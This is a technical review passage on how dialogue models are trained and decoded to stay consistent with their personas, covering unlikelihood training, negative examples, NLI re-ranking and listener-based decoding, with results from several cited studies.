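*H(q)* is the unpredictability of the human replies, which the model can't change. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the human one. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) states that the supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of the training replies.

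A model that reached this minimum for every persona and conversation would contradict its persona exactly as often as people do, which is rarely. If people with blonde personas said "brown" in 1% of cases, so would the model. It would need no negative examples to learn this, and it would make no errors of its own that could build up over a conversation.

The missing penalty therefore can't explain contradictions by itself. It matters because real models have limited data and generalise imperfectly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about false statements in general. A model that perfectly matched an error-free training distribution would make no errors, but it would need "prohibitively large training data".

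Persona dialogue is far from this ideal. Almost every combination of persona and conversation occurs only once in PersonaChat, with a single recorded reply. One reply doesn't show whether "brown" is absent because it would be a contradiction or because the speaker happened to say something else. The model has to learn the difference from thousands of other conversations. A labelled contradiction supplies that information directly. This is the best argument for negative examples, even though they aren't necessary in principle.

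### How much the persona helps

Learning to use the persona may also reduce the loss only slightly. Suppose that knowing the persona lowers the loss by 3 nats (the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms) on one token in 120, or once in every ten replies of 12 tokens. Each of those tokens becomes about 20 times as likely, for example rising in probability from 4% to 80%, but the average loss falls by only 3/120 = 0.025 nats per token. For a model with a perplexity of 11.4, like the one in *Don't Say That!*, perplexity would fall to 11.4 × *e*^−0.025, or about 11.1. A developer who compared models by perplexity could easily overlook this difference, although it would separate a model that gets its hair colour right from one that usually gets it wrong.

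These numbers are invented, and people in PersonaChat use their personas more often than that. Cao, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *A Model-Agnostic Data Manipulation Method for Persona-based Dialogue Generation*, used an NLI classifier to check 65,719 replies against each sentence of the speaker's persona. They found 26,693 pairs in which the reply entailed the sentence. One reply can entail several sentences, so by this count at most 41% of the replies expressed a persona fact. The classifier was right about 91% of the time on Dialogue NLI's validation data. Human raters judged that 53% of the real replies in a sample of 200 were consistent with at least one persona sentence.

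Both shares are high for dialogue data. In a similar check reported in *BoB* (2021), annotators found that only 1% of randomly chosen replies in PersonalDialog, a social media dataset, were related to the speaker's persona. Even in a test set with more persona-related conversations, the share was 28%. *A Stack-Propagation Framework for Low-Resource Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2024) calls PersonaChat "persona-dense". But few of the *words* in PersonaChat depend on the persona. In a reply like "I have really short hair and it is blonde", the persona determines "short" and "blonde", but most of the other words depend on ordinary grammar and phrasing.

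If 40% of replies contained one word that depended on the persona, that would be about one token in 30. Saving 3 nats on each of those tokens would lower the loss by 0.1 nats per token, and perplexity would fall from 11.4 to 10.3. Zhang and colleagues measured a benefit of about the same size, since the perplexity gap between their Profile Memory model and the plain model without a persona amounts to 0.1 nats per token, or just under 3% of the loss.

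But this improvement disappeared with the rewritten personas, so Profile Memory had apparently learned to copy words from the persona more than to use its meaning. Copying is an easy way to reduce the loss on recorded replies, but it does not prevent a reply like "i hate country music", which shares three of its four words with "i love country music".

### Changing the data and keeping the loss

Cao and colleagues blamed the training data for poor persona consistency. PersonaChat is small compared with ordinary dialogue datasets, which have millions of utterances, and each example is harder to learn from. Most replies relate to only one persona sentence, so the model has to find that sentence among four to six. The researchers tried to fix both problems without changing the model or the likelihood loss.

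They first simplified each example by keeping only the reply, a persona sentence that the reply entailed, and the partner's last line. This gave them the 26,693 pairs, which they used to create new ones. They used one language model to replace some words in the persona sentence, or another to rewrite its ending. If a changed word also appeared in the reply, they changed it there too. Otherwise, a chatbot trained on the simplified examples wrote a new reply. They also reworded the partner's lines by translating them into another language and back. After filtering for fluency and consistency, they had 26,700 new examples. They trained the final model on the simplified and new examples first, then on the original data.

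Raters judged whether each of 200 generated replies was consistent with at least one persona sentence:

| Model | Original data | Cao and colleagues' data | Real human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | 30.4% | 51.3% | 53.1% |
| GPT-2, pretrained on other text | 50.8% | 54.8% | 53.1% |

The Transformer improved greatly without any negative examples. Simplifying the examples accounted for part of the improvement. When Cao and colleagues put the irrelevant persona sentences and earlier conversation back, in a version without the newly created examples, an automatic consistency score fell from 0.454 to 0.352. This fits the gradient analysis well, because the model can reduce its loss much more by using the persona when the input has only one persona sentence and the reply is known to depend on it.

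The result for GPT-2 is less impressive, since a gain of 4 percentage points on 200 replies could be chance. GPT-2 already expressed its persona about as often as people did, so it had little room to improve. The measure also doesn't count contradictions. A harmless reply about the weather would score zero, while a reply that agreed with one persona sentence and contradicted another would score one. Better data clearly made the weaker model use its persona more, but these ratings don't measure how many contradictions it removed. A model can express its persona clearly and still favour contradictions, as the Hugging Face entry in the ConvAI2 competition did when it made its persona easy to recognise but often ranked contradictory replies first.

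### Theory on learning from correct examples alone

Several theoretical papers have asked how far a model can get with only correct examples. Kalai and colleagues connected generating valid text with the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid. A language model can do the second task if one treats every text above a certain probability as valid. When the training data contains no errors, they proved that:

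$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here *err* is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and *err_iiv* is the share of texts it misclassifies when half are valid and half are errors. |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of possible errors, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually small after pretraining. If the last two terms are negligible and the model misclassifies 20% of the texts, at least 40% of its output is wrong.

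The bound is most informative for questions with few right answers and many wrong ones, such as somebody's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because it has no pattern to work them out from. A persona contradiction is different because the persona states the relevant fact. It is more like another of their examples, in which DeepSeek-V3 had to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. The information was in the prompt, but the model failed to use it. For errors like this, the theory leaves open the possibility that more positive examples could help.

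Other results make a stronger case for negative examples. In these results, a language is a set of valid strings, and the learner sees only strings from that set. Suppose the learner knows that either every whole number is valid or every whole number except one is. However many numbers it has seen, any number it hasn't seen could be forbidden or could just not have appeared yet. If the learner assumes that every number is valid, it may keep making the same error forever. If it avoids numbers it hasn't seen, it may never produce everything it is allowed to. A single negative example, the forbidden number labeled as invalid, would show the learner which number to avoid and that all the others are valid.

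Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this conflict arises for most collections of possible languages. In those cases, a large class of models, including next-token predictors, can't learn from positive examples alone to produce all valid strings and no invalid ones. With negative examples, this becomes possible for every countable collection. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) found the same divide for detecting errors in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. A detector trained only on correct statements fails for most collections, but adding labelled errors makes detection possible for every countable collection.

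These theorems don't contradict the argument about perfect training, because their standard is stricter. In the work by Kalavasis and colleagues, a model fails if it can produce even one invalid string, however unlikely. Every chatbot that samples from a softmax fails this test, since a softmax gives every token some probability. Persona consistency depends instead on how often contradictions occur. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) moves the theory closer to this standard by letting a learner keep making errors, as long as they become rarer and rarer. Some collections that can't be learned under the older rule, which allows only a finite number of errors, can be learned under this one. The theorems also leave out what a pretrained model already knows, for instance that blonde hair is not brown.

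### An experiment with wrong answers

In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) measured the value of negative examples using multiple-choice questions instead of dialogue. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a pretrained language model with 7 billion parameters, on 6,615 school science questions with their correct answers. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 60% to 66%. The correct answers became more likely, while the most plausible wrong answers became only slightly less likely. This qualifies the result from *ORPO*, where the unwanted replies became more likely, but the practical problem is similar, since training on correct answers did little to separate them from plausible wrong ones.

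Hamdan and Yuret then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the same questions with wrong answers. To answer a new question, they took the log-probability of each option under the first copy, subtracted its log-probability under the second, and picked the option with the highest result. Accuracy rose to 81%. Most of the improvement came suddenly, and increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added almost 15 percentage points. So few wrong answers can't have taught the model much science. Hamdan and Yuret concluded that the model already had the knowledge and the wrong answers helped bring it out.

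Plausible wrong answers, such as "salt water" for a question asking which substance is a compound, worked best. Unrelated phrases still raised accuracy to about 70%, so not all of the gain came from learning about specific mistakes. For a chatbot, "Mine is brown" is like a plausible wrong answer because it is on topic, grammatical and wrong only for this persona.

Both copies learned through the ordinary likelihood loss, so the experiment is evidence that wrong answers contain useful information, but not that the loss needs a penalty. Hamdan and Yuret got their "penalty" by subtracting one copy's score from the other's when choosing an answer. That works for a fixed list of options, but they note that the combined model can't easily generate text.

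## Unlikelihood training, the first explicit penalty, 2019 to 2024

Long before Hamdan and Yuret's experiment, Li and colleagues built a penalty into training, an approach that also works for chatbots that write their own replies. The second loss in their paper *Don't Say That!* (2019) comes from unlikelihood training, a method several of them had introduced earlier that year to stop language models from repeating themselves. In dialogue, they used it to discourage repetition, copying, overuse of common words and contradictions.

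### The unlikelihood loss

Take a reply *c* that contradicts the persona *P* or the conversation *h*, and let *c_t* be its token at position *t*. The unlikelihood loss is:

$$L_{UL}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\left(1 - p_\theta(c_t \mid P, h, c_{<t})\right)$$

Training minimises this together with the likelihood loss on good replies:

$$L(\theta) = L_{MLE}(\theta) + \alpha L_{UL}(\theta)$$

The penalty on a token is close to zero when the token's probability is low and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. The number *α* sets the weight of the penalty. When Li and colleagues used the loss to reduce overused words, raising *α* from 1 to 1,000 brought the chatbot's share of common words down to the human level but increased perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4.

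Suppose the persona is blonde and the negative example is "My hair is brown". The table shows one training step of size 1 with *α* = 1, applied directly to the scores. The probabilities are invented but match the earlier examples, with 1% for the opening "My hair is" and 60% for "brown".

| Token | Probability | Penalty, −log(1 − *p*) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| My | 10% | 0.11 | −0.10 |
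| hair | 11% | 0.12 | −0.11 |
| is | 90% | 2.30 | −0.90 |
| brown | 60% | 0.92 | −0.60 |

The penalties add up to about 3.4, and two-thirds of that comes from "is", which contradicts nothing. The loss penalises predictable words the most, and these are often harmless.

The last column comes from the gradient. If the penalised token has probability *p_c*, the derivative of its loss with respect to its score is *p_c*. The derivative with respect to the score of any other token *i* is −*p_c p_i* / (1 − *p_c*). A training step therefore lowers the penalised token's score and raises all the others in proportion to their current probabilities.

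The likelihood loss on "My hair is blonde" also lowers the score of "brown" by 0.60, so with *α* = 1 the explicit penalty on "brown" is no stronger than this indirect one. But the explicit penalty also works in contexts missing from the recorded replies, such as after "Mine is".

The penalty also doesn't indicate which word is right. If the model starts with 5% for "blonde", 60% for "brown" and 35% for "black", one step of the penalty alone reduces "brown" to 34%. Nearly all of the lost probability goes to "black", which rises to 61%, while "blonde" rises only to 5.5%. The model has to learn from other examples that "black" is wrong too, or that "blonde" is right.

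### Results on Dialogue NLI

Li and colleagues took their positive and negative examples from Dialogue NLI, applying the likelihood loss to entailing and neutral pairs and the unlikelihood loss to contradictory pairs. The training data had about 95,000 naturally entailing pairs, 105,000 triple-entailing, 110,000 neutral and 110,000 contradictory. For the full-dialogue task, they put the second sentence of a pair after a real PersonaChat conversation whose persona or earlier lines expressed the same fact as the first sentence.

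The trained models did much better on the tests that the ordinary chatbot had failed:

| Type of line | Perplexity, two sentences | Chosen over a contradiction | Perplexity, full dialogue | Chosen over a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailing | 9.1 | 96% | – | – |
| Triple-entailing | 26.6 | 85% | 21.5 | 89.0% |
| Neutral | 39.4 | 78% | 40.3 | 69.8% |
| Contradictory | 248.9 | – | 63.5 | – |
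| Ordinary PersonaChat replies | 11.9 | – | 11.8 | – |

The perplexity of contradictions rose twentyfold on the two-sentence task, from 12.5 to 248.9, but less than doubled on full dialogues, from 35.9 to 63.5. The model still preferred a contradictory line to a neutral one in 30% of cases. One likely reason is that the two-sentence task gives the model the relevant fact directly, while in a full dialogue the model has to find it among several persona sentences and everything the speaker has said. But the perplexities exaggerate the difference, since the model chose triple-entailing lines over contradictions slightly more often in full dialogues than after a single sentence.

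The best evidence that the model learned to use the context comes from examples that pair the same reply with different contexts. Before unlikelihood training, "I love running" had almost the same perplexity whether the speaker had just said that they liked running or that they didn't. Afterwards, its perplexity was 3.1 when consistent and 226.9 when contradictory. A model that had only learned to avoid certain sentences would not show this difference. The penalty also helped with near-copies, though less. When a line changed 12 years in real estate to fifteen, training raised its perplexity from 3.1 to 17.6, so it was now less likely than the consistent version but still quite predictable.

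Li and colleagues compared the new models with one that had not trained on Dialogue NLI, so the 310,000 positive pairs may account for some of the improvement in choosing between lines. The pairs probably don't explain the twentyfold rise in the perplexity of contradictions.

The more important gap, which Nie and colleagues later pointed out, is that Li and colleagues never tested whether the chatbot contradicted itself less in conversation. They did use human judges for two of the other problems. People preferred the answers of a model trained against repetition, and preferred talking to a chatbot trained against overused words. Training in those experiments penalised text the model had written, whereas the training against contradictions penalised sentences written by people, most of which the chatbot might never have produced.

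### Harmless words and neutral replies

Penalising every token of a contradictory reply can damage consistent replies that start the same way. Suppose the training data contain "My hair is blonde" as a positive example and "My hair is brown" as a negative one, equally often and for the same persona. After "My hair", the likelihood loss raises the probability of "is" and the unlikelihood loss lowers it. If that probability is *p*, the combined loss at this position is:

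$$-\log p - \alpha \log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at *p* = 1/(1 + *α*). With *α* = 1, the best probability for "is" would be only 50%, and the other half would go to words that people rarely write there. With *α* = 0.1, it would be 91%. The last word has no such conflict, because giving "blonde" a probability of 100% minimises both losses.

This could make a chatbot's replies incoherent, which Shea and Yu list as a drawback of penalising contradictions token by token. They cite *Refine and Imitate* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020) for this, but Shi and colleagues only remark that changing the training objective "may lead to uninterpretable behaviors" and did not test unlikelihood training. Their chatbot, which tried to persuade people to donate to charity, learned from rewards for whole replies.

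Li and colleagues' results suggest a little damage. Perplexity on ordinary replies rose from 11.4 to 11.9, which means that each recorded token became about 4% less likely on average. The perplexity of triple-entailing lines rose more on the two-sentence task, from 17.5 to 26.6, even though training included such lines as positive examples. On full dialogues, the perplexity of these lines fell slightly. However, perplexity is a poor test for incoherence because it measures how well the model continues sentences that people started. A chatbot that went wrong after its own first few words could still score well.

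Another objection is that the positive set counts neutral and entailing replies equally. A chatbot could satisfy this training by never talking about its persona, since a comment on the weather counts as much as a consistent answer about its two cats. Neutral replies belong in the set because people make neutral remarks most of the time, but reward-based methods can at least score the two kinds differently. The perplexities show no sign that the model shifted toward neutral replies, since after training it still assigned higher probability to triple-entailing lines than to neutral ones.

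### Finding contradictions to penalise

Ordinary persona data contain very few negative examples. *MoCoRP* reports that an NLI classifier labeled 84% of the pairs of persona sentences and replies in the ConvAI2 data as neutral, and very few as contradictions. Dialogue NLI filled this gap for PersonaChat, but its labels don't transfer well to other kinds of conversation. Shi and colleagues trained a contradiction detector on it for their donation chatbot and found its performance limited, possibly because conversations about charity differ so much from PersonaChat.

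*BoB* avoided the problem by taking negative examples from MNLI, a general NLI dataset not built for dialogue. The first part of its network drafts a reply from the persona and the partner's message, and the second revises the draft using only the persona. Because the second part doesn't use the message, it can train on any pair of sentences, treating one as the persona and the other as the reply. *BoB* used about 131,000 entailing pairs from MNLI as positive examples and about as many contradictory pairs as negative ones. It left out neutral pairs and gave the negative examples nine times the weight of the positive ones.

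With unlikelihood training, entailing replies on PersonaChat had a perplexity of 7.3 and contradictory ones 83.4, a difference of 76.1, compared with 7.8 without it. Human raters scored the generated replies from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for a consistent reply, and the average was 0.60 with unlikelihood training and 0.48 without it. Fluency also rose, from 3.81 to 4.12 out of 5, which is evidence against the worry about incoherence.

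The gain in consistency is small compared with the tenfold increase in the perplexity gap, and with 100 replies per model it could partly be chance. Making a given set of contradictions improbable evidently has much less effect on the replies that a chatbot writes itself. *BoB* does make a good case that a lack of persona data need not be the main limit on consistency, since its model scored 0.62 for consistency even when trained on only an eighth of PersonaChat.

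Writers for DECODE, the dataset from Nie and colleagues, created contradictions by adding one or two lines to part of an existing conversation, and marked the earlier lines that their last line contradicted. Each writer could contribute at most 20 examples, and three other people checked each of the 4,121 contradictions in the validation and test sets.

The detector that scored 84.69% on live chatbot conversations compares the last line with each of the speaker's earlier lines separately and uses the highest contradiction score. It scored 93.19% on the human-written test conversations. A second detector, which read the whole conversation at once, scored 96.85% on the human-written conversations but only 70.03% on the chatbot ones. When Nie and colleagues removed the contradictions by deleting the earlier lines that the last line had contradicted, the second detector was right only 34.4% of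 the time. It had apparently learned what people sound like when they contradict themselves on purpose, and a chatbot trained to avoid the same examples might learn the same shortcut.

Detectors could supply negative examples automatically, but they raise many false alarms when contradictions are rare. In Nie and colleagues' raw chatbot conversations, their best detector found 74% of the 381 contradictions, but only 24% of the utterances it flagged were contradictions. Unlikelihood training on these labels would mostly penalise consistent replies.

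In *CDCONV*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) collected contradictions from chatbots instead of people. They read 200 ordinary conversations with two Chinese chatbots, EVA and PLATO, and found only about one contradiction per 30 turns. To get more, they wrote software that asked a chatbot a question and then followed up in ways that tend to produce contradictions, such as rephrasing the question, reversing its meaning or asking about something already mentioned. Human annotators marked 4,351 of the 11,660 resulting conversations as contradictory. In 70% of these, the chatbot contradicted something it had said earlier. In 18% it confused its role with its partner's, and in 12% it contradicted itself within one reply, for instance by answering a question about children with "No, I only have a daughter".

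Zheng and colleagues also showed that two sentences are often not enough to identify a contradiction. One chatbot said that it loved rice, then answered the question "Don't you like noodles?" with "I dislike!" Its two replies look contradictory only if the question is left out. A detector given only the chatbot's two replies was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 80.4% for one that was also given the rest of the conversation. Sentence pairs like those in Dialogue NLI can't teach a chatbot to tell apparent contradictions like this one from real ones.

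*A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* provides a larger set of chatbot replies, with 10,503 contradictions and 17,271 consistent replies from eight chatbots. The researchers used follow-up questions, such as asking someone who had hurt a toe in ballet whether they practised often. Three people judged each reply. The detector trained on DECODE scored 54.0% on one chatbot's replies and at most 65.5% on the others. A detector trained on the new data scored 69.0% to 80.0%, even though each test used a chatbot it had not seen in training.

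They found two reasons why human-written examples transfer poorly. Chatbots often contradict themselves within a single reply, as when one said it had been to a place and then said the place was in a country it had never visited. For seven of the eight chatbots, at least 8% of the sampled contradictions were of this kind, compared with none of 200 from DECODE. Chatbots' contradictions are also more ambiguous. When one person saw a contradiction in a human-written line, two others agreed in 78.4% of cases, but for chatbot replies they agreed in only 30.4%.

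Chatbots' own mistakes are therefore more relevant negative examples, but they are also harder to label. The researchers used their collection to train detectors and left using it to train chatbots for later work.

### Mistaken identity

Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, tested unlikelihood training in live conversation, on a chatbot that confused itself with its partner. The chatbot was the 2.7-billion-parameter Blender, fine-tuned on LIGHT, a collection of fantasy role-play conversations. In one example, it played a guest who met a thief in a barn, and it said, "I am not your friend, I am your thief!"

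Their negative examples came from replies the chatbot wrote during training. A classifier guessed which character was speaking in each reply. If it picked the wrong character, a second classifier went through the reply from left to right to find the tokens responsible. One version of the training penalised only the most misleading token, which should have spared most harmless words. Another penalised every token at which the second classifier picked the wrong character.

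People then held 100 conversations with each chatbot and marked its mistakes:

| Training | Replies with mistaken identity | Conversations with mistaken identity | Replies with no problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 6.45% | 35.1% | 76.0% |
| Unlikelihood, one token | 7.13% | 39.4% | 72.8% |
| Unlikelihood, all suspect tokens | 10.51% | 43.0% | 67.7% |
| Extra attention to the character description | 4.82% | 28.4% | 81.6% |

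Neither form of unlikelihood training helped. The increase from 6.45% to 7.13% could easily be due to chance, but the increase to 10.51% probably isn't. People also found both chatbots less engaging, and fewer of their replies were free of problems. These results are better evidence for the objection about reply quality than anything Shea and Yu cite.

Shuster and colleagues suspected that too many other tokens could lead to the same mistake, and that training had not penalised them. The gradient supports this explanation, because lowering the probability of "thief" raises that of every other word in proportion to its current value. "Robber" can therefore gain more probability than "guest", just as "black" gained more than "blonde".

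The classifier may also be partly responsible. It chose the right character out of 427 for only about 80% of unfinished sentences, so training must have penalised many harmless tokens. The experiment is therefore a fair test of unlikelihood training with noisy automatic labels, but it doesn't show how well the method would have worked with accurate ones.

A change to the network worked better than the penalty. Shuster and colleagues had it process the character's name and description again at each step of writing a reply, separately from the rest of the conversation. Mistaken identity fell to 4.82% of replies, against 1.34% for human players. In another experiment, they trained a chatbot to recognise who was speaking. It learned to pick the right character 87% of the time, but mistaken identity rose from 7.35% to 10.0% of replies. Both results fit the explanation that chatbots make too little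 use of their persona when writing replies, even when they have the information.

### DIRECTOR and the CRINGE loss

Two methods from 2022 kept negative examples but changed how training uses them. One of them, *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022), gives the network two outputs for each token. One output is trained on ordinary text to predict the next token as usual. The other is trained on labelled examples to classify tokens as desirable or undesirable. The chatbot combines both outputs to choose its next token.

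This should reduce the damage to harmless words. If "My hair is" begins as many good replies as bad ones, the classifier should neither favour nor reject "is", and the language model can still give it a 90% probability. The labels differ only at the next word, where the classifier can reject "brown". Arora and colleagues wanted to fix contradictions in standard language models, along with toxic and repetitive text. They reported that DIRECTOR avoided undesirable behaviour without lowering the quality of the text, and that it was more accurate and efficient than existing ways of steering a model with a classifier.

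*The CRINGE Loss* (2022) keeps a single output and replaces the penalty with a comparison. For each token in a bad reply, training picks another token to which the model already gives a high probability, then raises that token's score relative to the bad token's. The alternative is usually a sensible word, which should help with fluency, but it may not fit the persona. After "My hair is", the method could still favour "black" over "brown".

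Sample replies from this work also show the risk that a chatbot becomes consistent by changing the subject. An ordinary chatbot said it didn't gamble much, then said it just liked to go to casinos. In the same conversation, the chatbots trained with unlikelihood, DIRECTOR and CRINGE all avoided the contradiction, but none mentioned gambling, and each ended by asking about its partner's hobbies or free time.

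CRINGE training can also run in several rounds. After each round, the chatbot writes new replies, a classifier labels them, and the bad ones become negative examples for the next round. The penalty can then be updated as the chatbot's mistakes change, which isn't possible with a fixed collection like Dialogue NLI, but this approach again depends on a classifier that recognises those mistakes.

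## Correcting replies without retraining the chatbot, 2019 to 2020

Unlikelihood training changes the chatbot itself, but other researchers left the chatbot unchanged and altered how it picked its replies. Some used a second model that looks for contradictions, and others used a calculation based on the chatbot's own probabilities. The calculation can only work if likelihood training has already taught the chatbot something about personas, so it also gives evidence about why chatbots are inconsistent.

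### Re-ranking with an NLI model

Welleck and colleagues proposed the simplest correction alongside their ranking test. Their chatbot gives every candidate reply a score, *s_i*. A separate NLI model then compares the candidate with each persona sentence and outputs a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The candidate's contradiction score, *c_i*, is the highest confidence among the pairs labelled as contradictions, or zero if there are none. The new score is:

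$$s_i' = s_i - \lambda\,(s_1 - s_k)\,c_i$$

Here *s*₁ is the score of the chatbot's first choice and *s_k* is the score of the candidate in *k*th place, so the penalty is on the same scale as the chatbot's scores. The penalty's strength is set by *λ*. The experiments used *λ* = 1 and *k* = 10, so a first choice that certainly contradicts the persona drops to the score of the tenth candidate.

In the dialogue about Taylor Swift, the two replies that rejected country music had ranked highest, with scores of 0.261 and 0.203. The NLI model labelled both as contradictions with at least 98% confidence, and they dropped below "i really like country . do you have any pets ?"

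Re-ranking greatly reduced contradictions about what the speaker has or likes, and the chatbot also picked the real reply more often:

| Type of fact | Contradictory reply first, before | After | Real reply first, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker has | 32.5% | 9.0% | 30.2% | 37.3% |
| Likes | 17.6% | 4.1% | 16.9% | 18.7% |
| Attributes | 8.0% | 5.7% | 35.2% | 36.4% |

This test favours the method because the NLI model was trained on labels based on the same triples that define a contradiction in the test. In live conversations, which are a fairer check, people marked 23% of the chatbot's lines as contradictions without re-ranking and 19% with it. Adjusted for how strict each rater was, the figures were 25% and 16%. The chatbot probably improved, but by much less than in the ranking test.

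The NLI model also needs training data that resembles the conversations. One network labelled 90% of the checked Dialogue NLI pairs correctly after training on Dialogue NLI, but only 47% after training on SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. Always choosing the most common label would score 35%.

Li and colleagues pointed out that this work had improved a chatbot that selects replies rather than writing them. Nie and colleagues tried re-ranking on the 2.7-billion-parameter Blender, using their DECODE detector to choose among several replies Blender had written at the same point in a conversation. With re-ranking, the share of replies that people judged contradictory fell from 38.3% to 32.0% when Blender searched for the most likely reply, and from 31.8% to 25.6% when it sampled its words partly at random.

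The two versions had different weaknesses. The search often produced ten rewordings of the same contradiction, leaving no better option, and the detector still flagged 22.7% of the selected replies. Random sampling gave more variety, and the detector flagged only 1.1% of the selected replies. People still found contradictions in a quarter of those replies, so the detector had missed most of the remaining errors.

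*SimOAP* (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, 2023) took the idea much further by sampling 2,000 replies for each message. It kept the 100 whose words best matched the conversation, then used the one that an NLI model scored as most likely to entail a persona sentence. Human raters looked at 50 replies per system. For BoB, a chatbot that had already had unlikelihood training, they judged 70% of the replies chosen this way relevant to the persona and consistent with it, compared with 22% of its ordinary replies.

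Zhou and colleagues correctly concluded that dialogue models can produce good replies but do not select them. This doesn't show that the chatbot's own probabilities could identify the good replies. If a chatbot's replies didn't depend on its persona and 5% of them said "blonde", about 100 of its 2,000 replies would still fit a blonde persona by chance. In a test on 100 messages, the selected replies ranked 1,135th out of 2,000 on average by the chatbot's own probabilities, slightly worse than a random pick, so the information about which reply to choose came from the other models.

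### An imagined listener

Kim and colleagues wanted to improve consistency without an NLI model or contradiction labels. They adapted the Rational Speech Acts framework from cognitive science, in which a speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener will interpret them. In their version, the listener is a calculation of how likely each of three personas is to be the chatbot's. One is the chatbot's real persona, and the other two come from other conversations in the dataset. The chatbot then favours words that raise the probability of its real persona.

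Let *S*₀(*y_t* | *i*) be the probability that the ordinary chatbot gives to the next token if it receives persona *i*, with the same conversation and the same reply so far. Let *π_t*(*i*) be the listener's probability for persona *i* before that token. The listener updates its guess using Bayes' rule:

$$L_0(i \mid y_{\le t}) = \frac{S_0(y_t \mid i)^{\beta}\,\pi_t(i)}{\sum_j S_0(y_t \mid j)^{\beta}\,\pi_t(j)}$$

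The modified chatbot multiplies its ordinary probability by the result and rescales so that the probabilities of all tokens sum to 1:

$$S_1(y_t \mid i) \propto L_0(i \mid y_{\le t})^{\alpha}\, S_0(y_t \mid i)$$

The number *α* sets the listener's weight, and *α* = 0 gives the ordinary chatbot. *β* sets how much the newest token counts compared with the earlier ones. The listener starts with equal probabilities for all personas, and its probabilities after each token become the starting point for the next.

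Suppose the chatbot has blonde hair, the only comparison persona has brown hair, and the reply so far is "My hair is". The listener is undecided and *β* = 1. The probabilities in the first two columns are invented:

| Next word | Chatbot with its own persona | Same chatbot with the other persona | Listener's probability for the right persona | New probability, *α* = 2 | New probability, *α* = 8 |
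|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blonde | 20% | 5% | 80% | 42% | 92% |
| brown | 40% | 60% | 40% | 21% | 1% |
| long | 40% | 35% | 53% | 37% | 7% |

For "blonde", the listener's probability is 20/(20 + 5), or 80%. With *α* = 2, the word gets a weight of 0.8² × 0.20 = 0.128. The weights for "brown" and "long" are 0.064 and 0.114, and dividing each of the three weights by their total gives the new probabilities. "Brown" was twice as likely as "blonde" before this step and is half as likely after it. With *α* = 8, the chatbot almost always mentions blonde hair, even though "long" would also have been consistent.

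The choice of comparison personas makes a large difference, so Kim and colleagues also trained a separate network to choose them. For each training conversation, they found the persona that best helped the chatbot rank the real reply above other candidates, including contradictory ones. The network learned to retrieve such personas for similar conversations. The chatbot itself stays the same, but information about contradictions may have entered through the choice of personas, so random personas are a cleaner test of what the chatbot had already learned.

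### Results and costs

The listener greatly improved Blender's results on the Dialogue NLI ranking test. The last column is the remainder, the share of cases in which one of the ten random lines ranked first:

| Version of Blender | Real reply first | Entailing reply first | Contradictory reply first | Random line first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.8% | 27.3% | 42.4% | 11.5% |
| Listener, random personas | 21.8% | 38.0% | 30.6% | 9.6% |
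| Listener, learned personas | 22.5% | 44.1% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Original with NLI re-ranking | 24.9% | 44.7% | 6.0% | 24.4% |
| Learned personas with NLI re-ranking | 26.6% | 52.0% | 5.7% | 15.7% |

When the original Blender ranked either a contradictory or an entailing reply first, that reply was contradictory 61% of the time. The rate fell to 45% with random comparison personas and 31% with learned ones. The other two chatbots improved by similar amounts.

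NLI re-ranking removed far more contradictions, though it again had the advantage of training on the same kind of labels. Adding the listener to it barely reduced contradictions further, from 6.0% to 5.7%, a difference of about two of the 542 dialogues. But re-ranking alone put a random line first in 24.4% of cases, because it penalises contradictions without favouring replies that express the persona. Adding the listener lowered this to 15.7% and raised the share of entailing replies.

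The method also works with a chatbot's earlier statements in place of its persona. When Kim and colleagues gave the listener Blender's previous lines, Contradict@1 fell to 26.4%. But an automatic score for how well Blender's generated replies agreed with the PersonaChat conversation rose only from 0.57 to 0.58.

Human ratings, which cover TransferTransfo but not Blender, also showed a smaller benefit than the ranking test. On the scale from −1 to 1, TransferTransfo's average consistency rose from 0.53 to 0.61 with learned personas. Some of that gain could come from neutral replies becoming consistent ones, so we can't infer from it how many contradictions disappeared. Engagingness ratings rose from 2.48 to 2.55 out of 4, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

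One reason for the smaller benefit is that the researchers used *α* = 8 for ranking but only *α* = 2 for writing replies. Higher settings can ruin a sentence. In one example, the persona had five cats, worked in construction and enjoyed building houses. With *α* = 2, the chatbot wrote "i work construction. i'm a construction worker." With *α* = 8, it said that it built houses for its cats. With *α* = 10, it began "construction workers earn 5 cats so building houses affords us special pets" and ended in fragments. A ranking test can't reveal this problem, because people wrote all the candidates.

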